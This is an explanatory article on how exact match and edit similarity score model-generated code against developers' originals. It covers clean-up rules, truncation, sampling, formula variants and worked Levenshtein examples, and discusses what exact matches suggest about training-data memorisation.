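# Exact match and edit similarity in code generation, and what exact matches reveal about memorisation

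## Judging generated code against the code a developer wrote

Exact match and edit similarity are two scores for code generated by a language model. Both compare the model's output with the original code, which a developer wrote at the same place in a repository (a software project's files). Exact match is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as it takes more insertions, deletions and substitutions to turn one text into the other. Researchers use the two scores mostly to rank systems for code completion, the editor feature that suggests how to continue an unfinished line or function.

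Researchers also use these scores to study whether models memorise and reproduce their training code. An output identical to the developer's code is the best possible result when ranking completion systems, but in memorisation research it is a reason to investigate further.

### How a test item is made

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code. Software splits the code into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a name, part of a name or a bracket. Given a stretch of code, called the prefix, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Separate software picks one token, adds it to the end of the prefix and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches a length limit or a marker for the end of the line. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from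 the prefix and the tokens generated before it.

Greedy decoding always picks the token to which the model assigns the highest probability. Sampling, the main alternative, draws the next token at random, weighted by probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CARET*, describe one greedy completion per item as the normal practice in completion research. In their experiments with a small open model, a set of ten sampled completions contained the developer's exact line more often than the greedy completion matched it, by up to 18.4 percentage points. An exact-match rate under greedy decoding therefore measures only one output per item, and it can miss an original line to which the model gives a fair probability.

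A program creates each test item by removing a stretch of code from a file in a repository. The removed code is the target, which the model must produce, and everything before it in the file is the prefix. Some benchmarks also supply the code that follows the target, or fragments from other files in the same repository. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, built a benchmark called RepoEval with targets of different sizes: 1,600 single lines, 1,600 calls to functions defined in the repository, and 373 function bodies of 3 to 30 lines.

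Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmarks for code models, print an item that is small enough to follow in full. It comes from a Python file on GitHub, the public hosting site for repositories. The prefix ends inside a function called `phi_nonTerminal`. The function has just made an array of zeros named `F_s`, set some of its entries to 1, and stored the object's initial features under the name `bebf_features`. Then comes an unfinished line, `for ind, (F_s_ind, feature) in`, and there the prefix stops. The target is the rest of the line:

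`enumerate(zip(F_s, bebf_features)):`

Much of this follows from the prefix. The loop variables are a counter and a pair, which Python programmers usually get by applying `enumerate` to a `zip` of two sequences. The names inside the pair suggest which sequences to use. A competent programmer or model could therefore fill in the line without having seen the file before.

Suppose the model writes `enumerate(zip(F_s, self.initial_features)):` instead. The loop would behave identically, because `bebf_features` is only another name for `self.initial_features`, yet exact match is 0. Edit similarity gives this answer partial credit, since it is ten character edits away from the target. It also gives partial credit to `zip(F_s, bebf_features):`, which is eleven edits away but would almost certainly crash on the first pass, because Python would try to split a single feature into two parts.

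Other targets cannot be inferred from the current file. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a test for a class, `CaseConverter`, that is defined in another file. A model that received only the current file called the method `convert_camel_to_snake`, as the surrounding code suggests, but the method is named `camel_to_snake`. The model got it right once the prompt included the class. To collect such items, Ding and colleagues replaced imported classes with empty ones, ran a checker to find the names that no longer resolved, and placed the cursor shortly before them.

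### Comparing text or running tests

The alternative to comparing text is to run the code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made this the standard for generating functions from a description. They argued that text matching cannot account for the many programs that do the same job as the original but are written differently, and that developers judge code by whether it passes its tests. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes. The most common version is pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt. To reduce noise, one can generate n attempts at each problem and estimate its pass@1 as c/n, where c is the number that pass.

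In the completion benchmark *RepoMasterEval*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) hide, for example, three lines that add a new object to a graph and return it. They put the model's version in the gap and run a test that calls the function with a stand-in for the graph, then checks the returned object and the calls to the graph. The model's lines can pass even if they are worded differently from the original, but the result depends on the quality of the test. To check that quality, Wu and colleagues planted small faults in the original code, counted how many the existing tests caught, and wrote further tests where too many faults went undetected.

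Running tests takes work that text comparison avoids. The repository must have tests that cover the hidden code, and someone must install the project's dependencies and get it to build. The generated code should also run in isolation from the rest of the machine, because it might do anything. Zhang and colleagues scored lines and calls by text and used tests only for function bodies, which they drew from a separate set of small projects that were easy to set up. This is why RepoEval has 373 function bodies but 1,600 lines. In *Green AI*, Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026) say they scored one of their two benchmarks by text for the same reason. Running tests would have meant building complete software systems, which would have made the study smaller.

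Text comparison needs only two strings, so it works on files that do not compile, projects without tests, and languages for which unit tests make little sense. In *M2RC-Eval*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) could therefore apply it to 18 languages, including HTML.

Two arguments besides convenience support comparing generated code with a reference. Wang and colleagues argue that matching a single reference line is a reasonable stand-in for correctness when the target is one line, because a statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a function body. That seems right as a matter of degree, though the `phi_nonTerminal` item has at least two correct answers. Alizadeh and colleagues add that a completion in a real project ought to follow the project's naming conventions, so a score that falls when a name differs measures something developers care about. This argument works for names used elsewhere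 in the project, but is much weaker for local variables used only inside the function.

### Where the two scores came from and who uses them now

Edit similarity entered code completion research through a Microsoft tool that suggested whole lines of code. Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020), who describe the tool in *IntelliCode Compose*, wanted a score that reflected how people used it. In their example, the tool suggests creating one kind of optimiser (a training routine for neural networks) where the developer had created another. Exact match counts this as a failure, but a developer might well accept the suggestion and change the name, and the number of edits roughly measures that remaining effort. A year later, Lu and colleagues reported both exact match and edit similarity for line completion.

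The benchmarks of 2023 extended the use of exact match and edit similarity from single files to whole repositories. RepoEval, CrossCodeEval and RepoBench all used both scores. In *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2024), a model predicts the next line from the current file and other files that it imports. These benchmarks are still in use, and so are the two scores.

Code completion papers from 2025 and 2026 still report both exact match and edit similarity. *Hierarchical Context Pruning*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues, reports them on CrossCodeEval with greedy decoding, and *Late Code Chunking* (Oh and Lee, 2026) reports them on RepoEval and CrossCodeEval. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) reports only exact match, which it calls the standard metric for systems that fetch context from other files. Researchers keep using these metrics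 in large part so that they can compare new methods with earlier ones.

Edit distance is now used in training as well as scoring. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a model a higher reward during training when fewer character edits separate its output from the developer's code. Exact matches alone would be too rare for the model to learn from. Because this method directly trains a model to reproduce the developer's code, a rise in its match rate may partly reflect that training.

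Outside completion research, most evaluations run tests on the generated code. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), a survey, names pass@k as the standard automatic measure of whether generated code works. Benchmarks for coding agents run the project's tests on the agent's changes. SWE-bench Verified, for example, does this for fixes to real bugs. Some completion research also uses tests. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports pass@1 on functions with a span cut out, and *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) inserts completions of half-finished methods into the web framework Django and runs Django's own tests.

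Running tests and measuring similarity to a reference can give different results for recent models. In *DevBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 score almost the same on pass@1, at 43.3% and 43.5%, but DeepSeek's completions are closer in wording to the reference solutions. Similarity to a reference is evidently separate from whether the code works, and it may have several causes.

### Training data, contamination and memorisation

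One possible cause of an exact match is that the code was in the model's training data, the text used to set its weights. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output. The model's cut-off date is the date after which no text was added to the training data. Contamination means that the training data contains test problems or their solutions. Memorisation means that the weights store particular training sequences, so the model can reproduce them. Contamination does not guarantee memorisation, because a model can be trained on a file without retaining anything specific to it.

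Contamination is likely because both the training data and the tests come from public GitHub repositories. Chen and colleagues trained their model on Python files from 54 million of these repositories, so they wrote all 164 of their test problems by hand, noting that solutions to many existing problems were already on GitHub. Completion benchmarks cannot use handwritten problems because they are meant to test models on code that developers wrote for real projects. Liu, Deng and colleagues drew their test files from a version of The Stack v2, a collection of public code built for training code models, that holds 784 million files.

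The usual precaution is to pick repositories newer than the models' cut-off dates. Zhang and colleagues built RepoEval from projects created since January 2022, because the training data of the models they tested ended in 2021. But Liu and colleagues point out in their RepoBench paper that these repositories later became part of the training data of StarCoder, a newer open model. For RepoBench, they chose test code from after February 2023 and promised regular updates.

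Ding and colleagues filtered by more than date. They took repositories created between March and June 2023, left out forks (copies of existing projects), and dropped any repository containing a file identical to one in The Stack, the predecessor of the collection just mentioned. Then they gave each item to a small model with only the current file as context and removed every item it completed exactly. An exact match meant that the target was too easy to guess, or possibly that it was in the model's training data.

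These measures protect a benchmark against the models available when it is released. Oh and Lee's 2026 experiments on CrossCodeEval include Codestral, a model from 2024. The benchmark's repositories had been public for about a year by then, so Codestral could have trained on them, though the dates don't prove that it did. The same applies to any newer model tested on a 2023 test set that nobody has refreshed.

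The item from `phi_nonTerminal` is older still, and its file was on GitHub before any current model existed. If one of them completes the line with `enumerate(zip(F_s, bebf_features)):`, it may have combined a common idiom with the names in the prefix, or it may have reproduced a line memorised in training. Exact match is 1 in either case, so the score doesn't distinguish skill from recall.

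## How exact match and edit similarity are computed

Suppose a benchmark hides the last line of a method, `return self.count + 1`, which is 21 characters long including spaces. One model completes it as `return self.count - 1` (output A) and another as `return 1 + self.count` (output B). Neither is identical to the original, so exact match is 0 for both. Edit similarity is 0.95 for output A under the usual character-level formulas, but for output B it is either 0.62 or 0.81, depending on the formula.

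### Averaging exact match over a test set

OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the usual definition of exact match for a whole test set, which is the sum of the individual scores divided by the number of items. With N items, this is

EM = (1/N) × Σ 1[c(output) = c(original)]

where the sum runs over the items, 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and c is whatever clean-up the program applies to both strings before comparing them. In the strictest version c does nothing. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for invented names and arguments in completed code, uses this version and requires the two texts to agree byte for byte.

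A benchmark with several kinds of item can average scores over all items or give each kind equal weight. RepoBench, by Liu and colleagues, distinguishes the first line in a file that uses a given module from elsewhere in the repository, later lines that use it, and lines that use no such module. Its smaller Python completion set has 12,000, 5,000 and 7,000 items of these kinds, respectively. A model with exact match scores of 20%, 40% and 60% on the three groups would score 35.8% averaged over items but 40% averaged over groups. RepoBench's evaluation script prints each group's score and a weighted average.

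The number of items also limits how small a difference between two systems exact match can detect. RepoEval's line set has 1,600 items. If they were independent, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The real margin is larger because lines from the same repository resemble one another.

### Whitespace, comments and other clean-up

Most scoring programs ignore some differences in whitespace, but which ones they ignore varies. Trimming spaces at both ends is harmless for a single line. If the target is `return self.count + 1`, collapsing each run of spaces into one allows `return  self.count + 1`, with its extra space, to match, but not `return self.count+1`, which has no spaces around the plus sign. Removing all whitespace allows both to match. For Python targets of several lines, however, it can also match code that behaves differently, because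 indentation determines whether a statement belongs to a loop or comes after it.

Output D, `return self.count + 1  # next`, adds a comment to the original. It runs exactly the same way, but the eight extra characters make exact match 0 unless the scoring program strips comments first.

Applying the same clean-up to both strings can raise exact match but never lower it, since identical strings stay identical. Exact match can fall when a program cleans only the output. A scoring script hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, cleans only the output when it computes code similarity. It skips every output line that contains a backtick, a `#` or a `//`, evidently to exclude comments and formatting marks, and compares the first remaining line with the unmodified original. The script would discard all of output D because of its trailing comment, leaving an empty string and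 a similarity of 0. It would also discard `return self.count // 2`, in which `//` is Python's operator for whole-number division, even if the original were the same line.

Clean-up rules made for English work less well on code. The same script has a function for question answering that lowercases text and removes punctuation and articles. It treats plus and minus signs as punctuation, so it would turn both the original and output A into `return selfcount 1`. The script does not apply this function to code, but anyone who did would count an output with the wrong operator as an exact match.

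Some clean-up happens earlier, when researchers prepare the data. *Code Completion (token level)*, a documentation page for the CodeXGLUE benchmark, explains that placeholders replace all but the 200 most frequent text strings and the 30 most frequent numbers in the benchmark's completion data, partly because developers sometimes leave names, phone numbers and IP addresses in their code. If the original line had ended in a rare number, a model could match it by producing the placeholder. This makes sense for a completion tool, which doesn't need to guess phone numbers, but in a study of memorisation it would remove some of the most distinctive text in the file.

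### Where the output ends

A model often continues past the end of the target. Suppose it writes `return self.count + 1` and then, after a blank line, a further method:

```
    def reset(self):
        self.count = 0
```

This output, C, begins with the whole original but has 45 more characters, counting line breaks and indentation. Its exact match is 0 if the program compares the full output and 1 if it keeps only the first line.

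Cutting the output to its first line works for benchmarks that hide single lines, as long as the program first removes any blank line at the start. For longer targets, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, cut each output to the number of lines in the original. This raised exact-match rates by about 6 points for the base models, but by less than 1 point after fine-tuning (further training) on completions that stop exactly where the gap ends. Without the cut, part of the improvement from fine-tuning would have come from learning when to stop rather than what to write.

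The line-count rule uses information that a code editor would not have, because the number of lines in the finished code is unknown when a developer asks for a completion. Scoring the uncut output is therefore closer to judging what the developer would see on the screen, although cutting it first gives a better measure of how well the model can predict the missing code.

Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, studied whether such cutting is necessary. Their fine-tuned models scored better without it when the missing part was complete lines, but outputs still needed cutting when the gap was a random span that could start or end mid-line. The rule can also differ between models in the same comparison. *Delulu* capped the output of two models at the original's number of lines, because these models often repeated boilerplate or never stopped, and let the other models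 write up to 256 tokens.

For whole functions, a program can parse the output and keep the first complete function. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, extract a valid function this way after letting models generate up to 500 tokens. The cut depends on the syntax of the output rather than the length of the original, so an extra statement inside the function still prevents an exact match.

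*Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that scoring rules matter. In its task, a model fills in the value that a test expects, such as the right-hand side of an equality check. The paper compares ordinary fine-tuning with its new method, which generates a small set of extra weights for each repository. The table gives exact-match rates on repositories kept out of training, first with the paper's clean-up rule and then under strict equality.

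| Method | With clean-up | Strict equality |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 51.4% | 14.8% |
| One set of extra weights shared by all repositories | 47.4% | 7.5% |
| Extra weights generated for each repository | 63.8% | 63.8% |

The clean-up accounts for about 70% of the matches in the first row and 84% in the second. The new method scores highest of the three either way, but its lead over full fine-tuning is 12.4 points with the clean-up and 49 without it.

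Surplus text also complicates the scoring of whole patches. A patch is a list of changes to one or more files, divided into blocks called hunks. A script from the team behind the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench (2025) looks for exact copies of the developer's patch. After normalising both patches, it checks that the submission edits every file the developer edited and contains all of the developer's hunks. Additional hunks do not prevent a match, just as output C would match under a test that only checked whether it contained the original line.

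### One attempt or the best of several

Everything so far assumes a single output for each item. Greedy decoding provides one, and it usually gives the same text each time if the model and software stay the same. Sampling can give different text on each run. The example command in RepoBench's documentation samples at a temperature of 0.2, so two runs of the same model can produce slightly different exact-match rates, even though this low setting strongly favours the most probable tokens.

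The choice matters far more when researchers draw several samples and keep the best. Suppose that after `return` a model gives `1` a probability of 0.7 and `self` a probability of 0.3, and that `1` always leads to output B and `self` always leads to the original. Greedy decoding always produces output B, so exact match is 0. A single random sample matches the original 30% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten samples matches is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The expected exact match for the same model and item is therefore 0, 0.30 or 0.97, depending on which method is used.

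Edit similarity also rises. If output B has an edit similarity of 0.62, the expected score is 0.62 for greedy decoding, 0.73 for one sample and 0.99 for the best of ten.

Research on code completion mostly needs only one attempt per prompt, because an editor usually shows one suggestion. Several attempts are better for testing whether a model can produce a certain text. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, generated 20 outputs for each prompt when they looked for copies of benchmark solutions. They define a snippet as memorised if some prompt makes the model generate it, so a copy in any of the outputs is relevant.

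A program can also compare an output with several acceptable answers and keep the best score. If someone listed `return 1 + self.count` as a second acceptable answer, output B would count as an exact match. Code benchmarks taken from repositories rarely include a second answer, since the developer wrote only one version.

### Degrees of sameness between identical and unrelated

Software engineers had a vocabulary for partial copies long before language models. They call two similar pieces of code clones, and Roy and Cordy sorted clones into four types in 2007. Applied to the example, the types look like this:

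| Type | What may differ | A clone of `return self.count + 1` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whitespace, layout and comments | `return self.count + 1  # next` |
| 2 | Also the names | `return self.total + 1` |
| 3 | Also some statements, which someone changed, added or removed | `return self.count - 1` |
| 4 | The wording, while the behaviour stays the same | `return 1 + self.count` |

Meeus et al. and Siddiq et al. both ignore comments and whitespace when identifying type 1 clones. *Delulu*'s exact match is stricter because it compares code byte for byte, so output D is a type 1 clone but not an exact match. Stripping comments and all insignificant whitespace before the comparison makes the two measures nearly equivalent. Siddiq et al. removed comments from both the benchmark solutions and the generated code before running NiCad, a clone-detection tool.

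The two papers define type 2 differently. Meeus and colleagues describe it as the renaming of identifiers, such as variable and function names. Siddiq and colleagues use a definition that also allows different types and literals, which are values written directly into the code. By that definition, `return self.count + 2` is a type 2 clone, although it returns a different number.

Clone types and edit similarity can rank outputs differently. Renaming `count` to `total` takes four character edits and produces a type 2 clone, while changing a plus sign to a minus takes only one edit but produces a type 3 clone. Type 4 requires the same behaviour and places no requirements on wording, so it is not a looser version of type 3. Comparing the text alone cannot establish in general that two pieces of code are type 4 clones.

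### Counting edits with the Levenshtein distance

Edit similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. For output A, the distance is 1. For output B, inserting `1 + ` after `return ` and deleting ` + 1` from the end takes four insertions and four deletions, but fewer than eight edits might be enough. The standard algorithm finds the minimum by computing the distance between every pair of prefixes, one from each sequence.

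Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i elements of the original and the first j elements of the output. Turning i elements into nothing takes i deletions, and building j elements from nothing takes j insertions. This gives the starting values, and one rule gives all the others:

```
D(i, 0) = i
D(0, j) = j
D(i, j) = the smallest of
          D(i-1, j) + 1       delete element i of the original
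          D(i, j-1) + 1       insert element j of the output
          D(i-1, j-1) + s     keep or substitute
```

Here s is 0 if element i of the original equals element j of the output, and 1 otherwise. The rule works because any alignment must end with one of these three steps. If the best alignment ends with a deletion, for instance, the steps before it must be the best way of turning the first i−1 elements of the original into the first j elements of the output.

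A table for two lines of 21 characters is too large to fill in by hand, but the elements can be tokens instead of characters. Splitting at Python's natural boundaries gives six tokens each for the original and output B. The original runs down the side of the table, and output B runs along the top.

| | (start) | return | 1 | + | self | . | count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
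| return | 1 | **0** | **1** | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| self | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| . | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **2** | 3 |
| count | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| + | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | **3** |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | **4** |

For example, in the cell where `self` meets `self`, moving from above gives 3 + 1, moving from the left gives 2 + 1, and moving along the diagonal gives 2 + 0 because the tokens are equal. The cell takes the smallest value, 2. The bottom right-hand cell gives the distance between the complete lines, which is 4.

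The bold cells mark a route with the fewest edits. It keeps `return`, inserts `1` and `+`, keeps `self`, the dot and `count`, and then deletes the old `+` and `1`. The algorithm has no operation for moving text, so it counts a moved piece twice, as a deletion and an insertion.

Each cell takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time grows with the product of the two lengths. Two lines of 21 characters need 22 × 22 = 484 cells, and two function bodies of 1,500 characters need about 2.25 million. The program needs only the previous row to compute the next one, which keeps memory use low. If it only has to check whether two texts are within, say, ten edits of each other, it can skip every cell more than ten steps from the diagonal, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

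### Characters or tokens

Lu and colleagues compute edit similarity on characters for line completion in CodeXGLUE, as does *Delulu*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, compute it on tokens and average the result with a measure of how much the two programs' syntax trees agree. A syntax tree represents the code's grammatical structure, so the combined score depends on structure as well as wording.

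Dividing the distance by the longer length and subtracting the result from 1 gives these scores for the two outputs:

| Output | By characters | By tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A, `return self.count - 1` | 1 − 1/21 = 0.95 | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 |
| B, `return 1 + self.count` | 1 − 8/21 = 0.62 | 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 |

Output B's score falls by nearly half when edit similarity is computed over tokens instead of characters. The unchanged word `return` is six characters long and the misplaced `1` is only one, but each counts as a single token.

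Replacing `count` with a much longer name is one token edit, but it may take dozens of character edits. Character edits better reflect how much a developer would have to retype, while token edits better reflect how many separate decisions in the code differ. Tokenising by the rules of the programming language also ignores spaces around operators, so `return self.count+1` would be identical to `return self.count + 1`.

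Language model tokens are less suitable as units. Different models split the same text differently, so an output's score could depend on which model's tokens the program used.

CodeXGLUE scores its token-level task by token accuracy, the share of tokens that match the original at the same position, without using edit distance. In the documentation's example, the original imports `json` and calls `json.load(f)`, while the prediction imports `numpy` and calls `json.dump(open)`. Five of the eight tokens match, so the accuracy is 62.5%. Comparing by position works here because the model receives the true preceding tokens before each prediction. If the model instead continued from its own output, one extra token near the start would shift all later ones and sharply lower the score. Edit distance avoids that problem.

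### From a number of edits to a similarity

Eight edits are a lot in a line of 21 characters and very few in a file, so the distance needs scaling by length. In their RepoCoder paper, Zhang and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer string:

ES = 1 − distance / max(length of output, length of original)

The distance is never more than the length of the longer string, because one can always substitute all the characters of the shorter string and then insert or delete the rest. The score therefore stays between 0 and 1. A second script on Hugging Face implements the same formula and includes a function for scoring against several originals.

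Meeus and colleagues divide by the length of the original alone. This gives the same result whenever the output is no longer than the original, as with outputs A and B. When the output is longer, the number of edits can exceed the length of the original, making the score negative. Output C needs 45 deletions to become the 21-character original, so its score is 1 − 45/21 = −1.14. One such score can cancel out a perfect one in the average. Meeus and colleagues extract a single function before scoring, which removes much of the surplus text that leads to negative scores.

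In *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) count the characters that match from the start of the line to the first error, then divide by the length of the original. They count from the start because developers read and edit from left to right. Output A matches for 18 characters and scores 0.86, while output B matches for only 7 and scores 0.33. The score can exceed 1 if an output contains the full original and then continues, because the surplus characters are added to the count.

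The third common scaling comes from software libraries. Python's standard library includes `difflib`, a module for comparing sequences, and a popular package called `fuzzywuzzy` offers a function named `fuzz.ratio`. *When Are Names Similar Or the Same?* (2022), which introduces a tool for comparing names in code, gives the formula behind both:

ratio = 2M / (length of output + length of original)

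M is the number of matching characters, so the ratio divides M by the average length of the two strings. *FLAME* (2024), a paper on extending hierarchies of categories, writes the ratio as (L − d)/L, where L is the sum of the two lengths and d is a distance.

The two expressions agree if d counts only insertions and deletions. Each unmatched character then counts as one edit, so d = L − 2M. A substitution counts as two edits because it leaves one unmatched character in each string. For output A, M is 20 and the ratio is 40/42 = 0.95. For output B, M is 17 (`return`, a space and `self.count`) and the ratio is 34/42 = 0.81, well above the 0.62 from the longer-length formula.

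The two scores differ because the library ratio divides by the sum of the lengths, which is about twice the longer length, but doubles only the weight of substitutions. Each insertion or deletion therefore lowers the library ratio by about half as much as it lowers the longer-length score. If the program finds the best alignment, the library ratio is never lower than the longer-length score and is often higher. In an extreme case, `ab` and `ba` score 0 by the longer length and 0.5 by the library ratio.

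| Output | Edits | Longer length | Original's length | Library ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong operator | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B, reordered | 8 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| C, correct line plus another method | 45 | 0.32 | −1.14 | 0.48 |
| D, correct line plus a comment | 8 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Without clean-up, exact match is 0 in all four rows. Cutting at the first line would give output C a perfect score in every column, and removing comments would do the same for output D. How outputs B and D compare depends on the scaling. The two outputs tie when the program divides by the original's length, but D scores better in the other two columns.

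The same scoring script can give different results on two computers, depending on which packages are installed. *MATA* (2026), a paper on answering questions about tables, notes that `fuzz.ratio` falls back on `difflib` when the `python-Levenshtein` package is missing. `difflib` takes the longest shared block first and then looks for further matches on either side of it, so it can miss a better alignment. Given `ab1cdxyz` and `xyzab2cd`, it matches only `xyz`, for a ratio of 6/16 = 0.38. The best alignment matches `ab` and `cd`, for a ratio of 8/16 = 0.50. In strings of 200 characters or more, `difflib` by default also stops using very common characters as starting points for a match.

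Rounding adds a smaller distortion. `fuzz.ratio` returns a whole number from 0 to 100, so the ratio of 83.33 in the worked example for *MATA* becomes 83. In a function body longer than 200 characters, a single wrong character lowers the ratio by less than half a point, and the result rounds back up to 100. An edit similarity of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the two texts are identical.

### Which formula the benchmarks use

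Papers often report edit similarity without saying which of these formulas they use. RepoBench takes both exact match and edit similarity from CodeXGLUE, whose documentation for token-level completion lists `fuzzywuzzy` as a required package. Token accuracy doesn't need a string-similarity package, so `fuzzywuzzy` is likely there to compute edit similarity for line completion. Both benchmarks therefore probably report the library ratio, while RepoCoder's formula divides by the length of the longer string.

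One study can use both kinds of scaling. *Delulu* reports a normalised Levenshtein similarity to the original, but uses `difflib`'s matcher to decide whether an output is closer to the original or to a deliberately wrong version.

One paper could thus report an edit similarity of 81 and another 62 for identical outputs. The averages alone are not enough to convert one figure into the other, because the difference depends on how many of the edits in each item are substitutions. Exact-match rates have the same problem when the clean-up, the cut or the number of attempts differs. Scores from different scripts are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same name and come from the same benchmark. A fair comparison requires scoring both models' stored outputs with the same script.

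## What the two scores show together and what both miss

Exact match is easy to interpret but very strict, because an output with one wrong character gets the same 0 as an empty one. Edit similarity separates these two cases, but many different mixtures of good and bad outputs can produce the same average, so the average alone is little guide to a typical output.

Reporting both scores fixes part of this problem. If both use the same clean-up, every exact match has an edit similarity of 1, which gives a simple relation between the averages:

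mean ES = EM + (1 − EM) × mean ES of the misses

Here the misses are the outputs that do not match exactly. Rearranging gives their average quality:

mean ES of the misses = (mean ES − EM) / (1 − EM)

Suppose models P and Q both have a mean edit similarity of 0.70. Model P matches half of the targets exactly, and its misses average 0.40. Model Q scores 0.70 on every item, so it never matches a target. A developer using model P would get the intended line half the time and would probably delete the other suggestions, whereas every suggestion from model Q would differ from the intended line. The exact match rates, 50% and 0%, show this difference.

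### Four combinations of high and low scores

The table uses invented scores to illustrate four combinations. The third column follows from the first two.

| EM | Mean ES | Mean ES of the misses | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.92 | 0.73 | Usually the developer's wording, with close misses |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 | The right shape with a wrong detail, or a formatting difference |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.13 | All or nothing |
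| 5% | 0.35 | 0.32 | Failure, or a different solution |

When both scores are high, the model usually writes what the developer wrote, whether through skill or because it trained on the code.

Low exact match with high edit similarity often means that the model gets the structure of a line right but chooses a wrong name, number or argument. Extra text left in the outputs, or a formatting difference that affects nearly all of them, can produce the same scores. Recomputing exact match after a clean-up that removes more of these differences would distinguish the cases, because the rate would jump only if formatting or extra text was the problem.

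Copying from nearby code can also inflate edit similarity. If the target is `self.x_max = x_max` and the line above it is `self.x_min = x_min`, a model that repeats the line above scores 0.78. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on training completion models, separately counts incorrect completions whose first line repeats the last line before the gap or the first line after it.

Moderate exact match with low edit similarity means that the misses have almost nothing in common with the original. The test set may mix very easy items with very hard ones, or the model may do well on some items and return nothing, or far too much, on others. Memorising only some of the files could have the same effect. The design of the test can also contribute. *Codev-Bench* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which 20% of the targets are empty because the code is already complete and the model should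 add nothing. Any addition on these items has an edit similarity of 0, so edit similarity is as strict as exact match there.

When both scores are low, the model may have failed, or it may have solved the problem differently from the reference. Different solutions are common for whole functions, which programmers can write in many ways, and the only way to tell which happened is to run or read the code.

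These readings are starting points, since averages can still hide two very different groups of misses. A histogram of the individual items' scores, which the program has already computed, would show both groups.

### High scores for wrong code and low scores for correct code

The two scores can also be misleading together. In the earlier example, the original line was `return self.count + 1`. The output `return self.count - 1` is wrong and has an edit similarity of 0.95, while `return 1 + self.count` is correct and scores 0.62 when the formula divides by the longer length. Exact match is 0 for both, and any edit similarity cut-off that accepts the correct line also accepts the wrong one.

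Edit similarity measures how close an output is to the developer's original code, but the work needed to repair the output depends on how close it is to the nearest correct code. The correct line above needs no repair, even though it is eight edits from the original. If the original is correct, a repair takes at most as many edits as the distance between the output and the original. That distance doesn't measure how long a developer would take to notice the problem, and a single wrong minus sign is easy to miss.

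Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, found real examples of both errors in RepoBench. They used them to argue for REPOCOD, their own benchmark of 980 functions from 11 Python projects, which judges code by running the developers' tests. In one example, an output scored only 85 out of 100 on edit similarity. One version of the line was:

```
image_paths = [ip for ip in image_paths if is_valid_image(ip)]
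```

The other version used the name `image_path` instead of `ip`. The output was correct because the loop variable exists only inside the brackets, so both versions do the same thing.

The other example sets up a layer of a neural network. One version gives the layer's input size as `1024 + 64` and the other as `1024 + 176`. Liang and colleagues class this output as incorrect, and a layer with the wrong input size would normally crash when the network runs. The output's edit similarity is still 98. CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure of the code, scores the wrong output higher too, at 77 compared with 58 for the correct output.

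The size of the gap depends partly on the formula. The library ratio reproduces the published scores of 85 and 98 for the two pairs of lines, whereas dividing by the longer length gives about 73 and 96. Both formulas score the wrong output higher, because the renamed variable appears three times and the wrong number only once.

### How well the scores agree with tests

In *Excision Score*, Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) examined how often such errors occur for individual outputs. They gave nine models 984 pieces of buggy code in six languages, from the HumanEvalFix benchmark, and collected three corrected versions of each from every model. They then ran the tests on all 26,568 outputs and computed the correlation between passing and several text scores. The correlation for edit similarity was about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is useful but far too weak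 for judging a single output.

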